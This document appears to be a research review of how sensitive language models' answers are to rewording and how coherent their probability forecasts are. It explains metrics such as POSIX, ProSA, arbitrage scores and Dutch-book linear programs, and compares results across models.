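| Country | Answer to first wording | Answer to second wording |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Canberra, 95% | Canberra, 55% |
| Turkey | Ankara, 60% | Istanbul, 60% |
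| Brazil | Rio de Janeiro, 60% | Brasília, 60% |
| Morocco | Casablanca, 70% | Casablanca, 70% |

Accuracy is 50% with either wording, but the model changes its answer on two questions and its probabilities on three. Only on the Morocco question do both its answer and its probabilities stay the same, and that answer is wrong because the capital is Rabat.

When rewording a question changes a model's probability, we can calculate the resulting loss of accuracy without knowing the right answer. The average of the two credences in Canberra is 75%. The Brier score of that average is 0.04 lower than the average of the two Brier scores, whether or not Canberra is the capital. As with reordered examples, anyone who knows that the difference is irrelevant can therefore get a better score by averaging.

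### Early tests

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, the first widely used test of whether models answer reworded questions the same way. It has 328 fill-in-the-blank patterns for 38 relations, such as the one between a programme and the channel that first broadcast it. A consistent model fills the blank with the same word in every pattern for the same fact. All the masked models they tested, including BERT, did this poorly.

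*The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) tested text-generating models by changing one feature of a prompt at a time, such as its tense or a single noun. On one set of film reviews, OPT with 30 billion parameters averaged 81% accuracy on prompts like "Do you find this movie review positive?" and 64% when "commentary" replaced "review". Across five such synonyms, its accuracy varied by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT. On a second set of reviews, the larger model varied less than the smaller one, by 4 points compared with 8, so testing on only one set would have given a misleading impression of a clear size effect.

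### Conflicting results on size

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measured changes in probability. For each prompt, they produced 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with a different template (the labels, capitals and punctuation around the question) and 20 paraphrases. If wording $x_j$ leads to response $y_j$, which has $L_j$ tokens, the index for $N$ wordings is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{1}{L_j} \left| \ln \frac{P(y_j \mid x_i)}{P(y_j \mid x_j)} \right|.$$

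The index is zero if rewording the prompt never changes a response's probability. A value of 0.69 means that rewording typically changes a response's probability by a factor of two per token. The table gives the index for Llama 2 on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions and Alpaca's open-ended instructions.

| Change | Questions | 7B base | 13B base | 7B chat | 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
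| Template | MMLU | 1.120 | 1.160 | 0.809 | 0.858 |
| Paraphrase | MMLU | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.135 | 0.095 |
| Template | Alpaca | 0.202 | 0.177 | 0.164 | 0.134 |
| Paraphrase | Alpaca | 0.252 | 0.225 | 0.660 | 0.592 |

The larger model was less sensitive in six of the eight comparisons, including all four with paraphrases. But in the OLMo family, sensitivity was higher at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion for every type of change on both sets of questions. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that more parameters do not necessarily reduce sensitivity. The index does not measure whether answers are right, so a weak model that always picks the same letter looks very stable. This might explain the OLMo result on MMLU, but not on Alpaca.

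Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, measured changes in correctness over 12 versions of each prompt, some of which also assigned the model a role or made an emotional appeal. Their score is the chance that the model is right after one of two randomly chosen versions and wrong after the other. If it is right after a share $c$ of the 12 versions, the score for that question is

$$2c(1-c) \times \tfrac{12}{11}.$$

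Under this formula, the maximum average score falls as a model's accuracy rises. At 60% accuracy the average can be as high as 0.52, but at 95% it can't exceed 0.10. A larger model may therefore look more robust only because it gets more questions right.

Llama 3 70B was the most robust model Zhuo and colleagues tested, but the next two models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters. Three Qwen1.5 chat models, ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters, had similar scores. On one set of common-sense questions, a size trend appeared only when the prompt included solved examples, which helped the larger Qwen models more.

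The result least favourable to scale comes from *On the worst prompt performance of large language models* (2024), as reported by Sadrieh (2026) in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. The standard deviation of scores across prompts rose from 0.133 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to 0.156 in the 70-billion-parameter one, but the average score also rose. A model that scores near zero with every wording has little room to vary, so wording may not affect the larger model more relative to its average score.

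Sadrieh's own experiments show that the choice of measure can reverse the trend. After fine-tuning, Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters varied much less across wordings of individual questions than models with about one billion or fewer. The gap in overall accuracy between the best and worst wordings narrowed with size in Llama but widened in Qwen. Sadrieh updated all the weights of the small models but used LoRA for the large ones, so these differences may not be due to size alone.

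### A size trend inside the models

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, provide the broadest evidence that size helps. They masked words in a question to find out how combinations of words affect the model's log odds of giving the right answer. For two words $a$ and $b$, the interaction is

$$I_{ab} = v(a,b) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\varnothing),$$

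where $v$ is the log odds when only the words in brackets are visible. It measures the effect of seeing both words beyond the sum of their separate effects.

One question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed the label "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, while that of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed.

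If an interaction has rescaled strength $a$ with one template and $b$ with another, its relative change is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{(|a|+|b|)/2},$$

which ranges from 0 for no change to 2 for a change of sign. Qin and colleagues averaged this over the stronger interactions in 50 open models. The averages ran from 1.27 for the post-trained Qwen2.5 72B to 1.75 for the base model Mistral 7B. Within each series of models, sensitivity fell systematically as parameters increased. But even 1.27 is high, since an interaction that kept its sign would have to change about 4.5-fold to reach it. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token were more sensitive than models that use all of them.

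The main tests changed only letter case and separators in multiple-choice prompts, but a further test with paraphrases and reordered instructions on open tasks gave the same trends. The most plausible reading of these results and the paraphrase results for Llama 2 is that size does make answers more consistent, but only modestly. The largest model in the study has 72 billion parameters, so the study can't show how far the trend continues in today's biggest commercial models.

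Adding one solved example to the prompt reduces sensitivity to rewording more reliably than adding parameters does. All three teams that tested this found a reduction. In the base Llama 2 7B, one example cut the POSIX index, a measure of prompt sensitivity, from 0.160 to 0.035 on paraphrased MMLU questions.

### Base models and chat models

The findings on post-training conflict more sharply. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two open question sets. For each question, they sampled six answers to each of two paraphrases and measured what share of the variation in the answers' meaning came from differences between the paraphrases. A model that ignored wording would still score about 17%, because small samples differ by chance. On trivia, the base model scored 34% and the chat model 38%. On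 questions people had typed into a search engine, the scores were 26% and 32%.

Qin and colleagues found the opposite in almost all their pairs, which included these two models. Differences in the tests explain part of the conflict. In the POSIX results, the chat version of Llama 2 7B was less sensitive to changes in template than the base version, but more than twice as sensitive to paraphrases of open instructions. However, Qin and colleagues found post-trained models less sensitive to paraphrases of open tasks too, so the choice of measure probably also matters.

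Post-training often makes a model's probabilities more extreme, which affects the measures differently. Suppose a base model gives answer A 60% after one wording and 40% after another, with the rest going to B. If post-training multiplies the log odds by four, the probabilities become 84% and 16%. The POSIX index for this question rises from 0.41 to 1.62, and the share of variation due to wording, which Cox and colleagues measure, rises from 4% to 45%. The interaction measure stays the same because it rescales the log odds, which cancels the factor of four.

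Sharpening can also make answers more stable. If the base model had given A 90% and 80% under the two wordings, sharpening would have raised both probabilities above 99%. A chat model may therefore be steadier than its base model when one answer is clearly the most likely, and less steady when the top answers are close and the wording decides between them.

Both findings can be right. Post-training may make the way a model combines a question's words depend less on phrasing, while sharpening the model's probabilities turns the remaining differences into different answers. Using a higher temperature to flatten a chat model's probabilities before computing POSIX would test this.

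Another POSIX experiment partly supports this explanation. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama 2 7B's sensitivity to paraphrased Alpaca instructions was 0.267, close to the base model's 0.252 and far below that of the chat model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. But the same fine-tuning more than doubled the model's sensitivity to spelling errors, so sharpening by rewards can't be the only cause of increased sensitivity.

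Averaging over wordings also helped the chat model more than the base model. Cox and colleagues compared 12 samples from one wording with two samples from each of six paraphrases. They used AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. On trivia, spreading the samples across paraphrases raised AUROC from 79.2% to 83.6% in the chat model, but only from 87.5% to 88.1% in the base model.

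### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some apparent sensitivity to rewording comes from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation came from scoring by log likelihood and from rigid answer matching, which can reject a correct answer if it is worded unexpectedly. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the answers.

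Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring can also hide sensitivity. Those experiments mainly scored the overlap between a model's text and the reference answer. When Sadrieh instead scored the listed option each model rated most likely, the gap between the best and worst wordings narrowed in all four models. A model can rank the right option highest for every wording and still write different answers, and people who use chatbots see only what the model writes. But text overlap penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so the true sensitivity may lie between the two results.

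The POSIX index needs no answer key, but its MMLU results have a similar problem. Chatterjee and colleagues computed it over five tokens of output, although one letter is enough to answer, so changes in the text after the letter count as sensitivity. One of their 20 alternative templates also omits the question, though that may be a misprint. Both problems could help explain why changing the template had seven times the effect of paraphrasing on MMLU in the base Llama 2 7B.

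### Training models to ignore wording

Sadrieh trained four models on several wordings of each example from 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, but did not reliably reduce variation between wordings of the same question.

One reason may be that different wordings produce conflicting updates to a model's parameters. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, 57% of the parameters received updates in opposite directions from at least two wordings. Averaging these updates cancelled about a fifth of their size. Sadrieh therefore adapted a technique for merging separately trained models. It first discards the smallest updates from each wording. Then, for each parameter, it picks the direction with the larger total update and averages only the updates in that direction.

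This roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two small models, with little loss of accuracy. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA is the cause, but only a test with full fine-tuning could rule out an effect of model size. Another method, which penalises a model when its output probabilities change with the wording, worked best on the 8-billion-parameter Llama but did badly on both Qwen models. Sadrieh attributes this to the learned consistency not carrying over to new tasks.

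Training for consistency can also make a model consistently wrong. Sadrieh looked at the six cause-and-effect questions on which the small Llama model's answers had varied most. After training with the merging technique, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, and at least one of those answers was wrong. To avoid rewarding such failures, Sadrieh measures variation only on questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. This only partly works, because a question drops out of the measure if training makes the model answer every wording incorrectly.

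## How is the coherence of a set of forecasts measured?

Researchers measure coherence by asking a model for the probabilities of several related events and calculating how far the answers depart from the laws of probability. Negating and rewording a question test only two of those laws. The measures differ mainly in how they score a violation and how much random variation they allow. None of them requires knowing the outcomes, so researchers can apply them to events that are still years away.

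### The main checks

Four rules do most of the work:

- **Complement:** $P(A) + P(\text{not } A) = 1$. If rain tomorrow has a probability of 30%, a dry day must have 70%.
- **Conjunction:** $P(A \text{ and } B)$ can be no greater than $P(A)$ or $P(B)$, and no less than $P(A) + P(B) - 1$. If rain has 70% and wind has 60%, "rain and wind" must have between 30% and 60%.
- **Conditioning:** $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$. If a party has a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 40% chance of raising taxes if it wins, the chance that it wins and raises taxes is 20%.
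- **Expected evidence:** $P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)$. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of opening on time if a permit arrives this month and 20% if it doesn't. If the permit is as likely to arrive as not, the bridge must have a 55% chance of opening on time.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) builds an automated test from these four rules and six others. A language model combines forecasting questions into sets, such as "A", "B", "A and B" and "A or B". The forecaster then answers each question in a separate query, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. The test combines only questions that are relevant to each other, which excludes questions such as the value of SpaceX given the growth of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

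### De Finetti's theorem

In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that covers all these rules. Under this theorem, probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent exactly when no Dutch book exists against them. Coherent here means that some probability distribution agrees with every number in the set (Flaminio, 2021, *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*).

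One half of the proof is short. If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated prices has an expected profit of zero under it. A combination of bets that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected profit, so no such combination exists.

The other half rests on a geometric idea, which *Probabilism for Stochastic Theories* (2018) credits to de Finetti. The credences in A and in "not A" are the coordinates of a point in the plane. The coherent points form a line segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the point (0.5, 0.6) lies above it. A line parallel to the segment separates it from the point, and the weights on the two credences in that line's equation give the winning bets. The weights are equal, so the bettor sells equal amounts of both tickets, collects 1.10 and pays out exactly 1. With more events, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but the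 argument is the same.

The theorem covers only guaranteed losses. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* (2014) also defines a "weak" Dutch book, a set of bets that can lose money and at best breaks even. The man who was certain that Brazil would win the World Cup had coherent credences, but he was still vulnerable to a weak Dutch book because he would have paid a euro for a ticket that could never return more than a euro.

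### Profit in a market that reacts

A Dutch book at fixed prices shows whether a set of forecasts is incoherent, but not by how much. Doubling every stake doubles the loss, so a forecaster who is off by one percentage point can lose as much as one who is off by fifty. Filbry and colleagues therefore use Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test.

Paleka and colleagues obtain a finite number by letting the prices react. They treat the model's credences as the opening prices in a market whose operator adjusts each price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns $\ln(p'/p)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$ if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The arbitrage metric is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee across all the questions in a set:

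$$V = \max_{p'}\; \min_{\omega}\; \sum_i \begin{cases} \ln \dfrac{p'_i}{p_i} & \text{if event } i \text{ happens in } \omega, \\[2ex] \ln \dfrac{1-p'_i}{1-p_i} & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the outcomes that are logically possible. A conditional question whose condition fails contributes nothing.

For a complement check, let $a$ be the credence in A and $b$ the credence in "not A". The trader moves the two prices to $t$ and $1-t$. Raising $t$ increases the profit if A happens and lowers it if A doesn't, so the guaranteed profit is highest where the two are equal. Solving for that point gives

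$$V(a, b) = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

With credences of 0.5 and 0.6, this is $-2\ln(\sqrt{0.20} + \sqrt{0.30}) \approx 0.0102$. The trader lowers the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and earns that amount whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, a threshold they chose to match a forecaster who gives the Republicans and Democrats a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

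The formula compares two estimates of the same probability, $a$ and $1-b$. The conditioning check has the same form, with $x = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ as one estimate of $P(A \text{ and } B)$ and the direct answer $y$ as the other:

$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{xy} + \sqrt{(1-x)(1-y)}\right).$$

If a model gives the party a 50% chance of winning, a 60% chance of raising taxes if it wins, and a 20% chance of doing both, then $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.2$. The score is 0.013, which fails the check. Most of the other checks have no simple formula, so the researchers compute those scores numerically. Since every score is a profit in the same market, they can add up scores from different checks.

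### Allowing for random error

Paleka and colleagues' second metric, which they call frequentist, compares a violation with the random error of an honest but imprecise forecaster. This imaginary forecaster simulates the future $n$ times and reports how often each event happened. Its estimate of a probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For complements, the score is

$$v = \frac{|a + b - 1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a) + b(1-b) + 0.001}},$$

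where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. A pair fails if $v$ exceeds 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster with 400 simulations. An honest forecaster of this kind would fail about 1% of the time. Credences of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass. For rules that set bounds, such as conjunction, any answer within the bounds passes automatically.

The figure of 400 is a choice, not an estimate of how much any model's answers vary. A model that gives exactly the same answers every time gets the same allowance as one whose answers vary widely, even though its violations can't be due to chance.

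### A linear program for the whole set

A set of forecasts can pass every check on pairs of events and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election and a 0% chance to any two winning together. Each pair satisfies the conjunction rule, since $0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$, but the three candidates' chances add up to 150%.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, avoid this gap by searching for the best Dutch book against all the forecasts at once. They return to fixed prices and keep the profit finite by limiting the total stake to one unit:

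$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

In this formula, $p_i$ is the model's credence in event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens in outcome $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The formula is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. For the three candidates, the guaranteed profit is about 0.083 per unit staked.

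The guaranteed profit also equals the distance from the model's credences to the nearest coherent set:

$$\ell(p) = \min_{\pi}\; \max_i\; \bigl|(M\pi)_i - p_i\bigr|,$$

where $\pi$ is a probability distribution over the outcomes and $(M\pi)_i$ is the probability it gives to event $i$. To see why, imagine an opponent who picks the worst outcome for the bettor. Letting the opponent pick a probability distribution over outcomes changes nothing, because an average can't be lower than its lowest member. The minimax theorem, a standard result about such contests, then allows the opponent to choose first. Against a known distribution, the bettor does best to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible.

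Andrews and Sarkar asked models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in units of its standard deviation over the previous 60 trading days. One model gave 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two numbers sum to 0.7833, so the third is 0.0334 too high to match them. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one:

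$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.01113.$$

If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor receives a third of a unit on one ticket and pays out a third on another. If it falls outside, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 0.01113 per unit staked. The same number gives the nearest coherent forecasts. Raising the forecasts for the two narrow ranges by 0.01113 and lowering the forecast for the wide range by 0.01113 gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056. The first two now add up to the third, apart from rounding.

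For a single pair of complementary events, the linear program gives half the absolute difference between 1 and the sum of their forecast probabilities. The table compares this measure with the two metrics of Paleka and colleagues.

| Credence in A | Credence in "not A" | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist score | Fails both thresholds | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.0001 | 0.014 | no | 0.005 |
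| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.0082 | 0.128 | no | 0.045 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0102 | 0.143 | yes | 0.050 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.0070 | 0.115 | no | 0.015 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.0112 | 0.144 | yes | 0.020 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.0571 | 0.303 | yes | 0.050 |

Paleka and colleagues tolerate a gap of 9 percentage points near even odds, but not a gap of 4 points for an event with a credence of 2%. The linear program doesn't adjust for how likely the event is, a flaw they criticised in earlier linear measures. It gives the third and last pairs the same score, although the last pair puts the chance of "not A" at either 1% or 11%, a difference that would matter a great deal to an insurer. The linear program also makes no allowance for noise, so it counts any positive profit as incoherence. Rounding to four decimal places, as Andrews and Sarkar asked the models to do, can account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

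### Hidden causes and changes of wording

The expected evidence rule extends to any number of possibilities, and is then called the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests this law on facts that a model has to infer. The research organisation LawZero has proposed a predictor that could answer a question directly or by averaging over possible explanations. If a model violates the law, the two methods give different answers.

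In one of Potash's examples, three sources with different track records have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The hidden fact is whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. Separate queries ask for the probability of closure, the probability that the newspaper is careful or careless, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers fit together:

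$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307.$$

Let $P(X)$ be the model's direct answer and $D$ the answer built from its own parts in this way. The residual is the gap between them in log odds:

$$r = \ln\frac{P(X)}{1-P(X)} - \ln\frac{D}{1-D}, \qquad D = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z).$$

A model that got all the parts right but answered 40% when asked directly would have a residual of about 0.41. In log odds, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%. Log odds grow without limit in magnitude as a probability approaches 0 or 100%, so Potash first raises any probability below 1% to 1% and lowers any above 99% to 99%.

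A residual might come from an unstable answer that changes with the wording or from a lasting conflict between the model's judgments. To separate the two, Potash puts some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Let $r_{ik}$ be the residual on question $i$ with wording $k$, and $\bar r_i$ the average over the three wordings. The noise and the persistent incoherence are then

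$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \operatorname{var}_k(r_{ik}), \qquad \text{persistent} = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}\right)}.$$

Subtracting $\hat\sigma^2/3$ removes the noise that remains after averaging three wordings. A model with residuals of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on every question would have noise of 0.1 and a persistent part of about 0.40. A model with residuals of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 would have noise of 0.4 and a persistent part of zero, so averaging over wordings would remove its incoherence but not the first model's.

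Potash asked each wording only once, so the "rewording noise" includes variation that would occur even if the same wording were repeated. The estimate of persistent incoherence can't be negative, so it tends to be too high when the true value is near zero. Potash therefore counts persistent incoherence as detected only if the confidence interval excludes zero.

### What the checks can miss

A forecaster with no knowledge can pass many of the checks. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question satisfies the paraphrase, complement and expected evidence rules. This strategy also satisfies the conjunction rule and three more of their ten rules. It fails the conditioning rule, because $0.5 \times 0.5$ is 0.25, not 0.5, which gives an arbitrage score of 0.07. A low average score over many checks can therefore hide a failure on the few that require knowledge of how events are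 related.

The score also depends on which events the researchers ask about. Any single credence between 0 and 100% is coherent by itself. Adding events to the linear program can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. Two models' scores are comparable only if both models answered the same questions. A score of zero on one set of questions doesn't rule out violations on a larger set.

A model's answer to "what if you learned B?" doesn't guarantee how it will respond when it does learn B. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) define coherence by actual updates. They extend the martingale property, which researchers have tested with coin flips and which requires the current prediction to equal the expected later one. If the current credence is 50% and the expected later one is 60%, the gap $d$ is 0.1, and a bettor can be certain of winning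 up to $d/(1+d)$, or 9%, of the model's starting wealth. Reason and colleagues stress that coherence for one set of past data and one kind of update doesn't imply coherence for another.

A badly written question can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. One example question that Paleka and colleagues took from the forecasting site Metaculus is about whether SpaceX will land people on Mars. Its title says "before 2030", but under its detailed rules a landing up to 31 December 2030 counts. If someone wrote the negation from the title alone, a landing in mid-2030 would make both the question and its negation true, so a careful forecaster's credences in the two should sum to more than one.

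Paleka and colleagues use a second language model query to reject faulty combinations, and they acknowledge that matching the detailed rules of combined questions is difficult. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by building every event from numerical ranges, whose logical relations are certain. This makes the test narrower, since few of the questions people ask a chatbot can be divided into numerical ranges.

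## How coherent are model forecasts, and are stronger models more coherent?

Language models' forecasts often break the laws of probability when they answer related questions one at a time, and the size of the violations varies greatly between models. The forecasts are much more coherent when a model sees the questions together. In the few pairs that allow a comparison, larger models are more coherent than smaller ones, but coherence doesn't closely follow general ability. In a recent test of 15 models, an open model from August 2025 was more coherent than several frontier models from 2026.

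### Early tests

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for a way to find errors in models whose individual answers people can't check (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*). If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the check can't show which. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both very inconsistent. Some of their forecasts had a sporting record getting worse from one year to the next, which can't happen. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on checks other than Bayes' rule. Each check had its own scale, so the results don't show which rule the models broke most badly.

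Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found a pattern in the errors. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events in 2025, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined each model's answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

$$Z = P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

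Sums with equal numbers of positive and negative terms averaged close to zero. The more the positive terms outnumbered the negative ones, the further the total rose above zero. People's answers show the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that psychologists first proposed for people. A forecaster has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$ for each event but can consult it only by imagining $N$ random cases. The forecaster then combines these cases with a prior centred on 50%, which works like $\beta$ extra cases in which the event happens and $\beta$ in which it doesn't. This gives

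$$\text{average answer} = \frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, the average answer is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$. Underlying probabilities of 60% for A, 20% for "B and not A" and 80% for "A or B" become 58%, 26% and 74%, so $Z$ is 0.10 instead of zero. Every term includes the same constant, 0.1, and these constants cancel only if $Z$ has as many positive terms as negative ones.

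The complement rule still holds on average, since 60% and 40% become 58% and 42%, but individual answers vary widely. With eight imagined cases and an underlying probability of 50%, the credences in an event and its complement would add up to 90% or less, or 110% or more, about 80% of the time.

The larger Llama 2 and GPT models deviated less from zero, and their answers varied less when the researchers repeated a question. Under the sampling explanation, it is as if the larger models were sampling more cases. With 38 cases instead of 8, $Z$ would fall from 0.10 to 0.025. But the pattern is weak evidence for sampling, because a rival theory in which random noise distorts each judgment also fits it, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge.

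Paleka and colleagues counted how often individual sets of forecasts failed consistency checks. The table shows results for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, on questions taken from two forecasting sites or generated from news articles. A set fails if its arbitrage score is at least 0.01. When probabilities are near 50%, this means that the probabilities given to an event and its opposite add up to at least about 10 percentage points more or less than 100%.

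| Rule | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement sum to 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Rewording leaves the probability unchanged | 56% | 53% |
| An event is no more probable than one it implies | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | 24% | 23% |
| Conditioning | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

Many of the complement failures were large. The average score on that rule was 0.07 on one question set and 0.08 on the other. Near even odds, a score of 0.07 corresponds to two credences of about 63%, which sum to 126%. The failure rates for complements and rewordings are almost the same, so negation may not have been the main difficulty. Both rules compare two estimates of one probability, and o1-mini's estimates apparently changed a lot from one query to the next. The rules in the third and fourth rows accept any answer within their limits, so the lower failure rates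 there don't necessarily mean that o1-mini was better at applying those rules.

### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar made the widest of the recent comparisons. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probabilities of 14 events built from four ranges for the next day's return. They asked each question in a fresh session. Over 100 combinations of stock and date, the average arbitrage profit per unit staked ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts, so making the forecasts coherent would require changing at least one probability by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral. The difference between models was statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs.

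GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was more coherent than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. The models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, so the comparison doesn't control for the amount of reasoning. The task may also favour a model that applies a simple formula. The prompt expresses returns in standard deviations, so a model could take its answers from a standard bell curve, which gives 15.9% for a return below −1 and 34.1% for one between −1 and 0. Those answers would be coherent for all 14 events even if the model had no insight into the stock. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five repetitions for 95% of questions, which is consistent with it often following a fixed procedure like this one.

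Some of the remaining incoherence looks like faulty counting. In this study's example of a Dutch book, the model gave probabilities of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 for three ranges of returns. The prompt listed 60 returns, and these probabilities equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model had apparently counted the returns in each range. The first two ranges together make up the third, but 24 and 23 add up to 47, so at least one count was wrong. Miscounting would also explain why GPT-OSS-120B became less incoherent when the researchers supplied the correct counts, and much more incoherent when they told it to count the returns and use the proportions as a starting point.

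### Irrelevant remarks and linked events

Andrews and Sarkar ran all their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, which was nearly coherent to begin with. Adding an irrelevant remark to the prompt could increase its incoherence tenfold. The largest increases came when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or said they felt optimistic. Even mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% had a significant effect.

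A small pull towards a number is enough to do this. Suppose the gut feeling moves every credence 5% of the way towards 70%. The credences in the four ranges, which should sum to 1, then sum to 1.09. A bettor who bet equally against all four could secure a profit of 0.0225 per unit staked, about ten times the model's usual figure. An informative remark could reasonably change a forecast, but the new forecasts should still be coherent.

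Relevant information didn't reliably reduce incoherence either. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline raised it a lot. Asking about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead gave profits of 0.0070 to 0.0080, more than three times the profit from asking about the next day's return.

Incoherence also rose when the events were more closely linked. Adding joint questions about two stocks to the separate questions about each raised the profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit from the original 14 questions. Because adding events can never lower the profit, Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both. In the linked sets, the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities, while the joint questions in the other sets covered different ranges and had no such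 constraint. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison that used two days instead of two stocks.

### Seven frontier models on hidden causes

Potash tested whether newer models follow the law of total probability by comparing each direct answer with the one implied by the model's answers to separate queries. The table gives the average gap in log odds, the persistent incoherence and the rewording noise. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

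| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 (0.10–0.21) | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.15–0.27) | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 (0.19–0.34) | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
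| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 (0.20–0.33) | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

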